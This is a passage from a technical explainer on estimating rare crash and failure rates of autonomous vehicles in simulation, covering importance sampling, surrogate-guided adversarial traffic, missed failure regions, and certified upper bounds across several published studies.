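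Many of the failures involved heavy rain or direct sunlight. In one example, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car.

### Errors in the target distribution

To simulate the surrounding drivers, both teams trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of traffic on I-80, published by the US Department of Transportation. The differences between these networks defined a distribution over driving styles, and each simulation drew one style from it. Both teams assumed the rest of the target distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds, and Norden and colleagues also had to choose a distribution of weather.

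Suppose the tester uses π̂ in place of the correct target distribution π. Even with unlimited runs, the estimate then differs from the true failure rate by

∫ (π̂(x) − π(x)) f(x) dx

This error doesn't depend on the proposal, so a better proposal can't reduce it. Splitting has no explicit weights, but it draws its scenarios from π̂, so it converges to the same wrong value.

The weather in the OpenPilot test shows how large the effect can be. Its formulas produce rain in about 42% of simulations and always keep the sun above the horizon. Suppose a system fails in one of 5,000 rainy runs and one of 50,000 dry ones. It would fail about once in 10,500 runs if 42% of them were rainy, but about once in 26,000 if only 10% were.

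A tester who has stored the runs can correct this without rerunning simulations by multiplying the weights of rainy runs by 0.10/0.42 and those of dry runs by 0.90/0.58. It would be good practice to do this for several plausible distributions and report the range of estimates. But reweighting can't produce an estimate for driving at night, because no run took place in the dark.

Errors in the drivers' behaviour are harder to notice. A failure rate depends heavily on rare actions, such as braking hard for no reason, and a few videos of ordinary traffic contain little information about them. Norden and colleagues state that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the method still finds dangerous scenarios when the target distribution is wrong, which is a good reason to use it for debugging but not to trust the failure rate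 it estimates.

A perception error model can also get the target distribution wrong. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses obstacles in 1% of images and must miss one for a full second, or 20 images in a row, to cause a crash. If the misses were independent, the probability of this would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But a detector that misses a vehicle because of its unusual shape will probably miss it in the next image too, so the chance of missing it for the whole second could be close to 1%. The perception error model in the 2022 braking test accounts for the vehicle's type and position but otherwise treats each image separately. Its crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ may therefore reflect the independence assumption more than the quality of the detector.

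*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis similarly criticises companies that advertise billions of accident-free simulated miles. He argues that such totals mean nothing unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

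### A commercial truck that plain sampling could not crash

In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a test of a commercial planner. They simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck and added random errors to the vehicle's perceived position. They compared plain sampling with two directed methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose the most likely errors that still cause a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling works much like the cross-entropy method, but without a final weighting step. It repeatedly retrains a generative model on the least safe 30% of runs.

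| Method | Runs in the evaluation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Each directed method also used 1,000 training runs. A much simpler planner crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, so the errors were large enough to cause crashes.

The 94.6% and 3.1% figures both depend on how the method chose the errors, so neither is a failure rate. Warner and colleagues report how likely the errors were under the target distribution, but a weighted estimate also requires their probability under the proposal distribution. Even with those weights, an estimate from the adversary's runs would probably be far too low, because its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. The 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions, so the truck's crash rate is below about 0.15%, with 95%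 confidence. Splitting could perhaps give a more precise estimate, because the study already records the graded score it requires, the smallest distance between the vehicles.

That limit applies only to the assumed errors. The researchers chose a normal distribution instead of measuring a real sensor. They meant it to be at least as bad as any sensor that meets the safety requirement, so they expect a real truck to be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a reasonable way to handle the size of the errors, but the model draws a new error at each moment, so large errors in one direction are soon followed by errors in the other. The collisions required errors that pushed the perceived vehicle to the left for some time, and the chance that 20 independent errors all exceed one standard deviation to the left is about 10⁻¹⁶. A badly calibrated sensor could make the same error throughout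 the drive, and 2,000 runs without a collision give almost no evidence about the safety of a truck with such a sensor.

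## Reweighting long drives step by step

A tester who wants to know how a vehicle copes with a whole drive has to simulate many decisions by other drivers. Making those drivers more dangerous produces more crashes, but every altered decision adds a factor to the importance weight. After T steps, the weight of a run is the product

W = Π P(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the traffic situation at step t, uₜ is what the other drivers do, P is the probability of that action in natural traffic, and q is its probability in the test.

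### How small changes multiply

Suppose the car ahead brakes in 10% of steps in natural traffic, and the tester raises this to 23.4%. A step with braking then has a weight of 0.43, and a step without it 1.17. The squared weight averages 1.1 per step. If the steps are independent, these averages multiply, so over 100 steps the squared weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by this average, so 13,800 runs are equivalent to about one. If the tester alters only three steps, the average is 1.33, and the same 13,800 runs are equivalent to about 10,400.

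A typical run with 100 altered steps contains 23 brakings and has a weight of about 1/1,300. A run with ten brakings, the usual number in natural traffic, has a weight of about 400. Only one altered run in 2,000 has ten or fewer brakings, so a campaign of a few hundred runs will probably contain no such runs.

Altering many steps does not have to be ruinous, though. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the best probability for each action as

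q(u | s) = P(u | s) × Q(s, u) / V(s)

Here Q(s, u) is the probability that the tested vehicle will crash if another driver takes action u in situation s, and V(s) is the average of Q over that driver's natural actions. The step's weight is V(s)/Q(s, u). If nothing else in the simulation is random, Q(s, u) equals V in the next situation, so each denominator cancels the next numerator when the step weights are multiplied. Every crash from a given starting situation then has the same weight, however long the drive, as with the ideal proposal that the cross-entropy method looks for. However, Q is unknown for the tested vehicle.

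### Altering only the critical moments

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) approximate Q with a model of the tested vehicle and leave most of the traffic unchanged. They first model natural traffic using recordings of highway driving from Ann Arbor, Michigan. Every second, each simulated vehicle chooses one of 31 accelerations or a lane change to the left or right, with probabilities based on how often each choice occurs in the recordings. The test then changes some of these choices.

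1. For each possible action of each nearby vehicle, multiply its natural probability by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle. The sum over a vehicle's actions is its criticality.
2. If no vehicle's criticality is above a threshold, such as zero, let every vehicle behave naturally. The weight of this step is 1.
3. Otherwise, take the vehicle with the highest criticality. With probability ε, draw its action from natural behaviour. With probability 1 − ε, draw it in proportion to the products from step 1. All other vehicles behave naturally.
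4. Multiply the weight of the run by P/q for that one vehicle's action.

Suppose a vehicle in the next lane has a 0.1% chance of cutting in, and this is its only action that could cause a crash. With ε = 0.5, it cuts in about half the time. The step has a weight of 0.002 if it cuts in and 2 if it doesn't. No single step can have a weight above 1/ε.

The test altered five to seven actions per mile, about 1.6% of the actions nearby vehicles took. Each run covered 400 metres, so the weight of an average run had only one or two factors other than 1.

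Feng and colleagues tested two vehicles. AV-I uses the car-following formula IDM and the lane-changing rule MOBIL, while AV-II uses a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. AV-II crashed in 4.6% of runs in the altered traffic but only about once in 6.2 million runs in natural traffic, so its crash rate before weighting was about 285,000 times too high. After weighting, the crash rates for each of five crash types agreed with plain simulation to within the precision of the tests, about 30%.

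Reaching that precision took 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million for AV-I, a 500-fold reduction, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for AV-II, a 6,000-fold reduction. The AV-II figure is not very stable. When the researchers repeated that test ten times for each of three values of ε, the average number of runs ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, possibly because they stopped each test once the estimated error was small enough. A crash with a large weight would increase that error, but a test can reach the target before one occurs. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem.

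### Learning when to intervene

A fixed ε of 0.5 is unsuitable for longer drives. If a run passes through 20 critical moments without a dangerous action, its weight doubles each time and reaches about a million. With a 1% chance of a dangerous action at each moment, the weight reaches only 1.2, but dangerous actions become rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a neural network to choose this probability at each critical moment.

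The network receives no penalty for a run without a crash. The penalty for a crash grows with the run's importance weight, so minimising the average penalty also minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every run ends without a crash, and almost every moment in a run has no effect on the outcome.

Dense reinforcement learning removes uncritical states from the training data. A state is uncritical if no action by the surrounding vehicles would change the tested vehicle's chance of crashing. In practice, the researchers identify these states with a criticality measure that covers about the next second, then delete them and join the remaining critical states together. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the tested vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes and caused a collision. With the 28 steps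 in between removed, the network can link the crash directly to the cut-in.

In an experiment that only aimed to cause crashes, removing the uncritical states cut 99.3% of the steps from the training data. The network learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same settings made no progress. The simulator still runs the uncritical states during the test, with natural traffic and a weight of 1.

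When the network learned from traffic it controlled itself, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A network can reduce its average penalty by no longer producing crashes with large weights, and those crashes then disappear from its training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the training runs with a fixed 1% probability of a dangerous action.

The table shows how many runs the 2023 tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

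| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the two-lane highway, AV-I crashed in 0.32% of runs in altered traffic and 0.000016% of runs in natural traffic. The natural rate comes from 234 million runs, which implies only about 37 crashes and therefore a relative error of about 16%. The comparison is good evidence against a twofold error in the total crash rate, but weak evidence about a crash type that makes up a few percent of crashes.

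The real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on empty tracks among virtual vehicles. The much larger savings in these tests cannot be compared with those in simulation, because the researchers replaced the recorded driving behaviour with a simpler traffic model to make the tests practical. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the results mainly reflect its decisions in traffic rather than its ability to detect other vehicles.

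### When the tested vehicle differs from the model

The criticality measure depends on a surrogate that predicts how the tested vehicle will respond. In 2021, the surrogate consisted of IDM and a randomised version of MOBIL, the models behind AV-I, so the AV-I result is weak evidence that the method works for unfamiliar vehicles. AV-II is a better test because its learned policy differs from the surrogate, and its estimate still agreed with plain simulation. In 2023, the altered traffic that the network had learned for AV-I also worked for a second vehicle model without retraining, reducing the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000.

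This success has a physical explanation. If every other vehicle is far away, no controller can hit one within the next second. A cautious measure can therefore rule out many moments with little information about the controller. But this argument covers only collisions with other vehicles, and only when the measure accounts for what each vehicle could do in that second.

A learned controller can also turn an ordinary-looking situation into a dangerous one. Suppose AV-II had a known crash rate of about 0.16 per million runs, plus an unknown weakness that made it crash during certain gentle merges once in a million runs. The surrogate handles these merges easily, so their criticality is zero and they occur in testing only as often as in natural traffic. In 90% of campaigns of 100,000 runs, the tester would not see such a crash and would report about 0.16 per million, a seventh of the true rate.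 In most of the others, one crash with a weight of about 1 would add 10 per million to the estimate. As with the DeepMind filter, the estimate is unbiased but usually far too low.

The error can be worse when the measure picks the right moment but the wrong action. With ε = 0.1, any action that the surrogate classifies as harmless gets a tenth of its natural probability at a critical moment. If that action is actually the dangerous one, it occurs a tenth as often in the altered test as in plain simulation. The 2023 network could assign up to 99.9% probability to the action that the measure marked as dangerous, which would leave 0.1% for all the others.

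Some crashes don't depend on the surrounding drivers. A camera-based controller might swerve into the next lane because of a shadow, whatever the vehicle there does. By the 2023 definition, the moment before the swerve is uncritical even if a crash is almost certain, because no action by another driver would change the outcome. Altering the traffic can't make these crashes more frequent, so estimating their rate takes as many runs as plain simulation. In 2021, Feng and colleagues listed the lack of perception tests as a limitation and suggested that testers could alter the variables that affect perception the same way they alter traffic, if they can identify those variables.

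Small campaigns are especially likely to miss crashes that the measure overlooks. The number of natural runs in the table implies that the real car crashed about once in 800,000 runs on the highway track. If it had also crashed once in 1,000 runs for a reason that the measure overlooked, the 156 runs would probably not have included such a crash, and the reported rate would have been hundreds of times too low. Running a plain random test alongside the altered one, as proposed for the DeepMind filter, could reveal such crashes.

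Testers can also look at the weights of individual crashes. In the AV-II test, the average crash had a weight of a few millionths. A crash with a weight near 1 almost certainly came from a situation that the measure had classified as safe, so it deserves investigation even if the overall estimate looks plausible.

### Correcting the surrogate

Yang and colleagues, who include the lead researcher of the 2021 and 2023 studies, acknowledge that the 2021 method might underestimate the crash rate if the surrogate's unsafe situations don't include all of the tested vehicle's. They therefore combine several surrogates. They run the tested vehicle to learn its crash probabilities, concentrating on actions that are common in natural traffic and that the surrogates predict badly. They then choose the mixture of surrogates that best fits these probabilities. In overtaking scenarios, this was more efficient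 than testing in natural traffic or using the earlier method.

A mixture can cover more failures than a single surrogate, but it still misses any failure that all the surrogates miss. The mixing coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1, so if an action's crash probability is zero under every surrogate, it is also zero under the mixture. The learning step also updates only situations in which at least one surrogate predicts some chance of a crash. For a learned controller, the surrogates should therefore differ in how they fail, and IDM surrogates that differ only in their parameters would probably not be enough.

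More recent versions of the test still rely on a surrogate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) both estimate the chance of a crash from a model of human driving, and both use ε to limit the effect of the surrogate's errors. This protects against moderately wrong probabilities, but ε has no effect at moments that count as uncritical under the measure, because the traffic there is already natural. Researchers are still working on adapting the surrogate, for example in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025).

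### Learning from the tested system itself

A tester can avoid the surrogate by learning the proposal distribution from runs of the actual system. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network that maps the current state at each step to a distribution of disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors. The method alters every step, so it relies on the network learning probabilities close to the ideal ones.

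They compared it with plain sampling, with a cross-entropy method whose proposal ignores the state, and with an earlier reinforcement learning method. The table gives the average absolute error over ten campaigns of 50,000 runs, as a share of the reference failure probability.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
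| Balancing pendulum | 20 | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, so the right push depends on which way it is already leaning. The cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by 54%. The state-dependent proposal produced both kinds of fall, and its 6% error is about as large as the uncertainty in the reference value, which comes from 10 million plain runs with about 196 failures.

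These results show that an estimate can still be usable when 200 steps are altered, but they don't show that the method works for perception failures. The pendulum follows fixed rules, the car uses IDM, and the aircraft collision avoidance system received perfect information about the other aircraft. The method also learns from a graded measure of how close each run came to failure, so a network that fails without warning would cause the same problem here as it does for splitting.

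Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tried a similar approach on a problem with a known failure rate. An aircraft that can't steer drifts in gusts for ten steps and fails if it misses the runway, which happens about four times in 10 trillion landings. They trained a policy to choose the most likely gusts that still cause a failure, then added random variation and weighted each step. After 10 million runs, the estimate was 19% too low, with a standard error of 42% of the estimate. They report that partly trained policies consistently give underestimates and that accuracy tends to be worse on longer runs.

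They suggest using plain runs to set an upper limit on the failure probability, but even after 10 million landings without a failure, that limit would be about 750,000 times the true value.

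## Failure regions that sampling never reaches

In several earlier examples, the estimates were unbiased but usually too low because the proposal distribution almost never produced one kind of failure. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen without any sign in the results. They also proposed reporting an upper bound instead, which is safe if more severe scenarios are always at least as dangerous.

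### Covering one of two failure regions

Suppose a scenario has a single parameter, x, such as the sideways error of a position sensor, and x follows a standard normal distribution. The controller fails when x is above 4 or below −3.8. The upper region has a probability of 0.32 in 10,000 and the lower one 0.72 in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 1.04 in 10,000.

A tester who knows only about the failures near 4 uses a normal distribution centred there as the proposal, with the same spread as the target. The importance weight is then

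w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

About half the runs fail, and each failure has a weight of at most e⁻⁸, or 0.00034. After 10,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is about 0.32 in 10,000, with a standard error of 0.007 in 10,000, or 2% of the estimate. The true rate is more than three times the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

The estimator is still unbiased in theory. The proposal produces a value below −3.8 about once in 320 trillion runs, and such a failure has an average weight of about 23 billion. Multiplying this frequency by the weight gives 0.72 in 10,000, exactly the missing part. But only one in 32 billion campaigns of 10,000 runs would contain such a failure, and its estimate of the failure probability would be over two million. The estimate from every other campaign would be about 0.32 in 10,000.

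### Why the diagnostics look healthy

The true standard error of this estimate is about 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1, and nearly all of it comes from failures below −3.8. As in the humanoid example, the standard error calculated from the runs omits failures that the runs never reached. A proposal divided equally between the two regions would have a relative error of 2.3%, so the wrong estimate looks slightly more precise than the right one. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem, in which many failures with moderate weights make the sample variance seem reliable.

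The effective sample size doesn't reveal the missed failures below −3.8 either. Calculated from all the weights, it is usually only a handful out of 10,000 here, because passes near zero have large weights but add nothing to the estimate. It would be just as low if the controller never failed below −3.8 and the estimate were correct. Calculated from the failures alone, it is about 1,800, which looks reassuring.

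The effective sample size can be almost perfect even when most of the distribution is missing. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes a sampler that exactly matches one of eight well-separated clusters. Its effective sample size was 98% to 100% of the actual sample size, although it missed 87% of the probability. Trained neural samplers that covered two of the eight clusters had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. The weights are nearly equal within the clusters that a sampler covers, so the effective sample size stays high even though the other clusters are missing.

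If the tester can calculate both densities in full, the weights should average 1, but in the eight-cluster example they would average only 0.13. This check detects a proposal that misses much of the target distribution. It can't detect that the proposal misses the failure region in the worked example, which contains 70% of the failures but makes up only 0.007% of the target distribution.

### Dominating points

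A proposal avoids the problem if it covers every dominating point. A dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of the failure set, and in the worked example these points are 4 and −3.8. With several independent standard normal inputs, a dominating point a accounts for each failing scenario x that satisfies a · (x − a) ≥ 0. These scenarios lie on or beyond the plane that passes through a at right angles to the line from the average scenario to a. The tester needs enough dominating points to account for every failure.

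This condition limits the weights. For a normal proposal centred on a, the weight is

w(x) = e^(−|a|²/2 − a · (x − a))

No failure beyond the wall can therefore have a weight above e^(−|a|²/2), which is 0.00034 for the point at 4. On the near side of the wall, the second part of the exponent is positive and the weight can become very large. At −3.8, it is about 12 billion. If the proposal is an equal mixture of r normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, the limit beyond the wall is only r times higher.

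Arief and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a mixture has an efficiency certificate. This means the estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true failure rate, p, with a chosen confidence, and the number of runs required grows no faster than some power of log(1/p). If p falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, plain sampling needs 10,000 times as many runs, but log(1/p) only doubles.

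The theorem on underestimation covers failures above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3 and a proposal distribution centred on γ. The worked example uses γ = 4 and k = 0.95. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate converges to the probability of the upper region alone and omits the lower region. The relative error that the tester calculates then also grows only polynomially, which makes the estimator look efficient.

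### When a missing region is harmless

Missing a dominating point doesn't always matter. If the lower failure region started at −5 instead of −3.8, it would contain less than 1% of the failures. The true relative error would still be extremely large, but almost every campaign would give an estimate within a few percent of the true rate.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that variance is too strict a criterion in such cases. They require only that a moderate number of runs give an accurate estimate with high probability. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the target distribution, a proposal can meet this requirement as failures become rarer by covering only the most significant dominating points. This helps because finding every dominating point can be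 infeasible when a scenario has many inputs.

The proof, however, concerns the limit in which failures become extremely rare. In the worked example, the most significant point is −3.8, and a proposal centred there would give an estimate of 0.72 in 10,000, which is 30% too low. The tester also has to know that the most significant point is among those found, which is difficult with a black-box controller. Bai and colleagues warn about underestimation and consider the variance-based criteria safer when all the points can feasibly be found.

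Methods that adapt their proposals can miss important regions too. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes a test problem with three failure regions, where such methods easily overlook the third as failures become rarer. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that two existing methods gave biased estimates, and that the bias grew with smaller samples and rarer failures. Its own method, which spreads several proposals over the failure regions, was essentially unbiased in most cases. The researchers could notice the bias because these problems have known answers.

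### Enclosing every failure

The remedy proposed by Arief and colleagues assumes orthogonal monotonicity. The tester measures every input so that higher values are more severe. If a scenario fails, any scenario at least as severe in every input is assumed to fail too, so if a scenario passes, any scenario no more severe in any input also passes. The method has five steps.

1. Run a first batch of scenarios, using any method that finds failures, and record which ones pass.
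2. For each pass, mark all scenarios that are milder in every input as safe. With two inputs, each pass clears a rectangle.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures. Then shift its threshold until every scenario it labels safe lies inside the cleared area.
4. Find the dominating points of the set that the network labels dangerous. An optimiser repeatedly looks for the most likely scenario that the earlier points don't account for.
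5. Draw new scenarios from a mixture centred on these points, and use their weights to estimate the probability of the dangerous set.

The last step uses only the network, so it requires no further simulations. The estimate for the runway detector also came from a surrogate's labels, but those could be wrong in either direction. Here, if the assumption holds, the network can't label a failure as safe. It can only overcount dangerous scenarios, so the estimate is an upper bound. It has a relaxed efficiency certificate, which guarantees with high confidence that the estimate is not more than a chosen percentage below the true rate. The tester can also get a lower bound, because every scenario more severe than an observed failure must fail.

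The cleared area would give a valid upper bound even without a network, but its edge is a staircase with many unnecessary dominating points. In a test with two inputs, the staircase had 64 dominating points and the network's boundary had two, the correct number.

### Tests on formulas and a simulated car

In the two-input test, the failure probability was as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, and each method used 30,000 samples. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about half the true value, although the calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method was accurate when it used a mixture of two normal distributions. The upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though their first batch of samples came from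 the inaccurate cross-entropy runs.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) added a harder problem with five inputs, where scenarios outside a ball fail. Every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point, so no finite mixture can cover them all. The failure probability was about one in 85 million, and the cross-entropy method underestimated it even with a mixture of 75 normal distributions, again with a small calculated error. The upper bounds remained valid.

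The driving test simulated a car following a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds. The lead vehicle changed its throttle at random every four seconds, which gave 15 inputs. In 10,000 plain runs, the car never crashed. Splitting and the simplest cross-entropy method gave stable estimates, but these were probably too low, since two more flexible methods gave higher ones. The true rate is unknown, and the more flexible methods could underestimate it too.

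Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. Those runs would estimate an upper bound on the crash rate with a relative sampling error of about 1%, but the bound itself may be well above the true rate.

The tested car was also unusually simple. It used IDM and had weak brakes, with a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s² in one example and 4 m/s² in another. It crashed when the vehicle ahead slowed down faster than it could. Orthogonal monotonicity is plausible for such crashes, because harder braking by the lead vehicle generally makes a crash more likely. The evidence for it is a set of plots that vary two of the first five inputs at a time and hold the others constant, which leaves most combinations of the 15 inputs unchecked. A learned controller would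 be a much harder test. Warner and colleagues similarly criticize research on learned importance sampling, which they say has been limited to simple planners such as IDM.

### Deep Importance Sampling

An upper bound ten times the true rate is little help in choosing between two perception networks with similar error rates. Arief, Cen and colleagues therefore aimed to estimate the rate itself in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. Their method also trains a classifier and centres the proposal on its dominating points, but it doesn't force the classifier's dangerous set to enclose every failure. It then runs the actual system on the new samples and weights the observed failures.

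MicronNet, a neural network that recognises traffic signs, was tested by adding random noise to each pixel of 32-by-32 images. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) extended this work with a driving test in which one car cuts in ahead of the tested car while another follows closely behind. It also introduced an iterative version of the upper bound, which collects further runs near the edge of the dangerous set.

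| | Signs, stronger noise | Signs, weaker noise | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from plain sampling | 8.6 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | about 6 in 100,000 |
| Deep Importance Sampling estimate, as a multiple of that rate | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Upper bound, as a multiple | 10.0 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Iterative upper bound, as a multiple | not reported | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Reduction in runs, Deep Importance Sampling | 2-fold | 43-fold | 2.4-fold |
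| Reduction in runs, upper bound | 4-fold | 154-fold | 13-fold |

The number of plain runs needed for a 20% relative error implies the cut-in failure rate. The estimates are much closer to the reference rates than the upper bounds are, but the reference rates are also uncertain. At two failures in a million, the 18 million plain runs would contain only about 36 failures, for a relative error of about 17%. A ratio of 1.02 between an estimate and its reference rate therefore doesn't rule out a 20% underestimate.

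For the traffic signs, the optimiser spent 72 hours finding dominating points and stopped after the first 100, although there were far more. The savings in the table don't include this time. Because the search stopped early, the proposal could have missed an important region. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a much weaker certificate of correctness than the upper bound.

### When a milder scenario fails

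Orthogonal monotonicity is hard to justify for a perception network. Suppose some pixel noise makes a network misread a traffic sign. The assumption requires the network to still misread the sign if every pixel becomes brighter. But brightening the whole image may restore the contrast between the sign and the noise, or move the image back towards the network's training data. The published upper bounds for MicronNet were above the reference rates, but the theorem can't guarantee this if the assumption is false.

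An isolated failure region can make the "upper bound" an underestimate. Suppose a camera-based controller faces glare and braking by the vehicle ahead, modeled as independent standard normal variables. It fails when braking exceeds 4. It also fails when both variables are between 1.00 and 1.03, because a reflection makes it lose sight of the vehicle. Hard braking causes 0.32 failures per 10,000 scenarios and the reflection causes 0.51, for a total of 0.83.

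A single passing run with both variables at 1.5 would mark the reflection as safe. If the rest of the first batch is well placed, the method might overestimate the hard-braking failures by 25% and report an upper bound of 0.40 in 10,000, about half the true rate. Most methods for finding failures would concentrate on hard braking and rarely test the conditions in which the reflection occurs. Even 10,000 runs drawn from the target distribution would have a 60% chance of missing it.

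The tester can check existing runs for contradictions. If a failing scenario is milder in every input than a passing one, the assumption is false. But this check weakens as the number of inputs grows. With 15 independent inputs, only about one in 16,000 random pairs of scenarios has one that is milder than the other in every input. A batch without contradictions may therefore contain hardly any pairs that could have produced one.

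When there are many inputs, each pass also rules out failure in very little of the scenario space, so the upper bound becomes looser. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* reports that the bound's excess grows extremely fast with the number of inputs. Randomness in the simulator is a separate problem, because one lucky pass would mark every milder scenario as safe.

For systems that violate the assumption, Arief and colleagues suggest training a model to convert the inputs into new variables that satisfy it. The model would have to place the reflection among the severe scenarios, which is difficult if nobody has observed that failure.

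### Drawing a fixed share from the target distribution

Owen's safeguard is a defensive mixture that draws a tenth of the runs from the target distribution. It does not require monotonicity or a complete list of failure regions, and it keeps every weight to at most 10.

In the opening example, this makes the missing region far easier to reach, but the mixture still hits it only about once in 140,000 runs. A campaign of 10,000 runs misses it 93% of the time, and the estimate is again 0.32 in 10,000. If one run hits it, that failure adds 10 in 10,000 to the estimate, making it about ten times too high. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure requires about 414,000 runs.

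With enough runs for a trustworthy estimate, the mixture is worse than plain sampling. It needs about 6.7 million runs to reach a true relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs about 960,000, because most of the failures are in the region that the targeted runs never reach and only a tenth of the mixture's runs can find them. A defensive mixture therefore limits the error from a missed region but isn't a substitute for finding it.

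### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

The limit on the weights makes it possible to calculate an upper limit that allows for failures nobody has observed. In April 2026, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived one for defensive mixtures. If a share α of the runs comes from the proposal that targets failures, the largest possible weight is W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

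p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, p̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The square root allows for the variation that the tester has observed. The last term allows for rare outcomes with large weights that may be absent from the sample, which is the danger in the opening example.

The guarantee holds even if the proposal misses some failure regions. It requires that the tester can calculate both densities, that the target distribution is confined to the starting conditions being certified, and that the simulator correctly classifies each run as a pass or a failure. The runs must also be independent draws from a fixed mixture, so runs used to build the proposal can't count towards the limit.

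In the opening example, with 10,000 runs and a 10% share from the target distribution, a typical campaign would give a 95% upper limit of about 86 in 10,000. This limit is correct but more than 80 times the true rate. Plain sampling would give a lower limit, about 4.7 in 10,000 for 10,000 runs with one failure. Almost all of the 86 comes from the last term, and reducing that term to 1 in 10,000 would take about 860,000 runs.

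Dietrich and colleagues tested the limit on two systems with much more common failures. One was a car that had to brake behind another vehicle. They calculated its supposedly safe starting conditions for a deceleration of 8 m/s² and then simulated a deceleration of only 3 m/s², which gave a failure rate of 0.85%. The new limit approached this rate faster than the standard limit from plain sampling. The other was a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights and failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the new limit was 1.38% and the standard one 1.43%. The learned failure region had missed some of the quadrotor's failures, but 85% of the runs came from the target distribution, which could still reach them.

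Both systems used conventional control rules and failed often enough for plain sampling to find many failures. The advantage disappears when failures are very rare, because the last term is always larger than the limit from a plain sample with no failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million runs would take about 86 million runs with 10% drawn from the target distribution, compared with three million plain runs with no failures.
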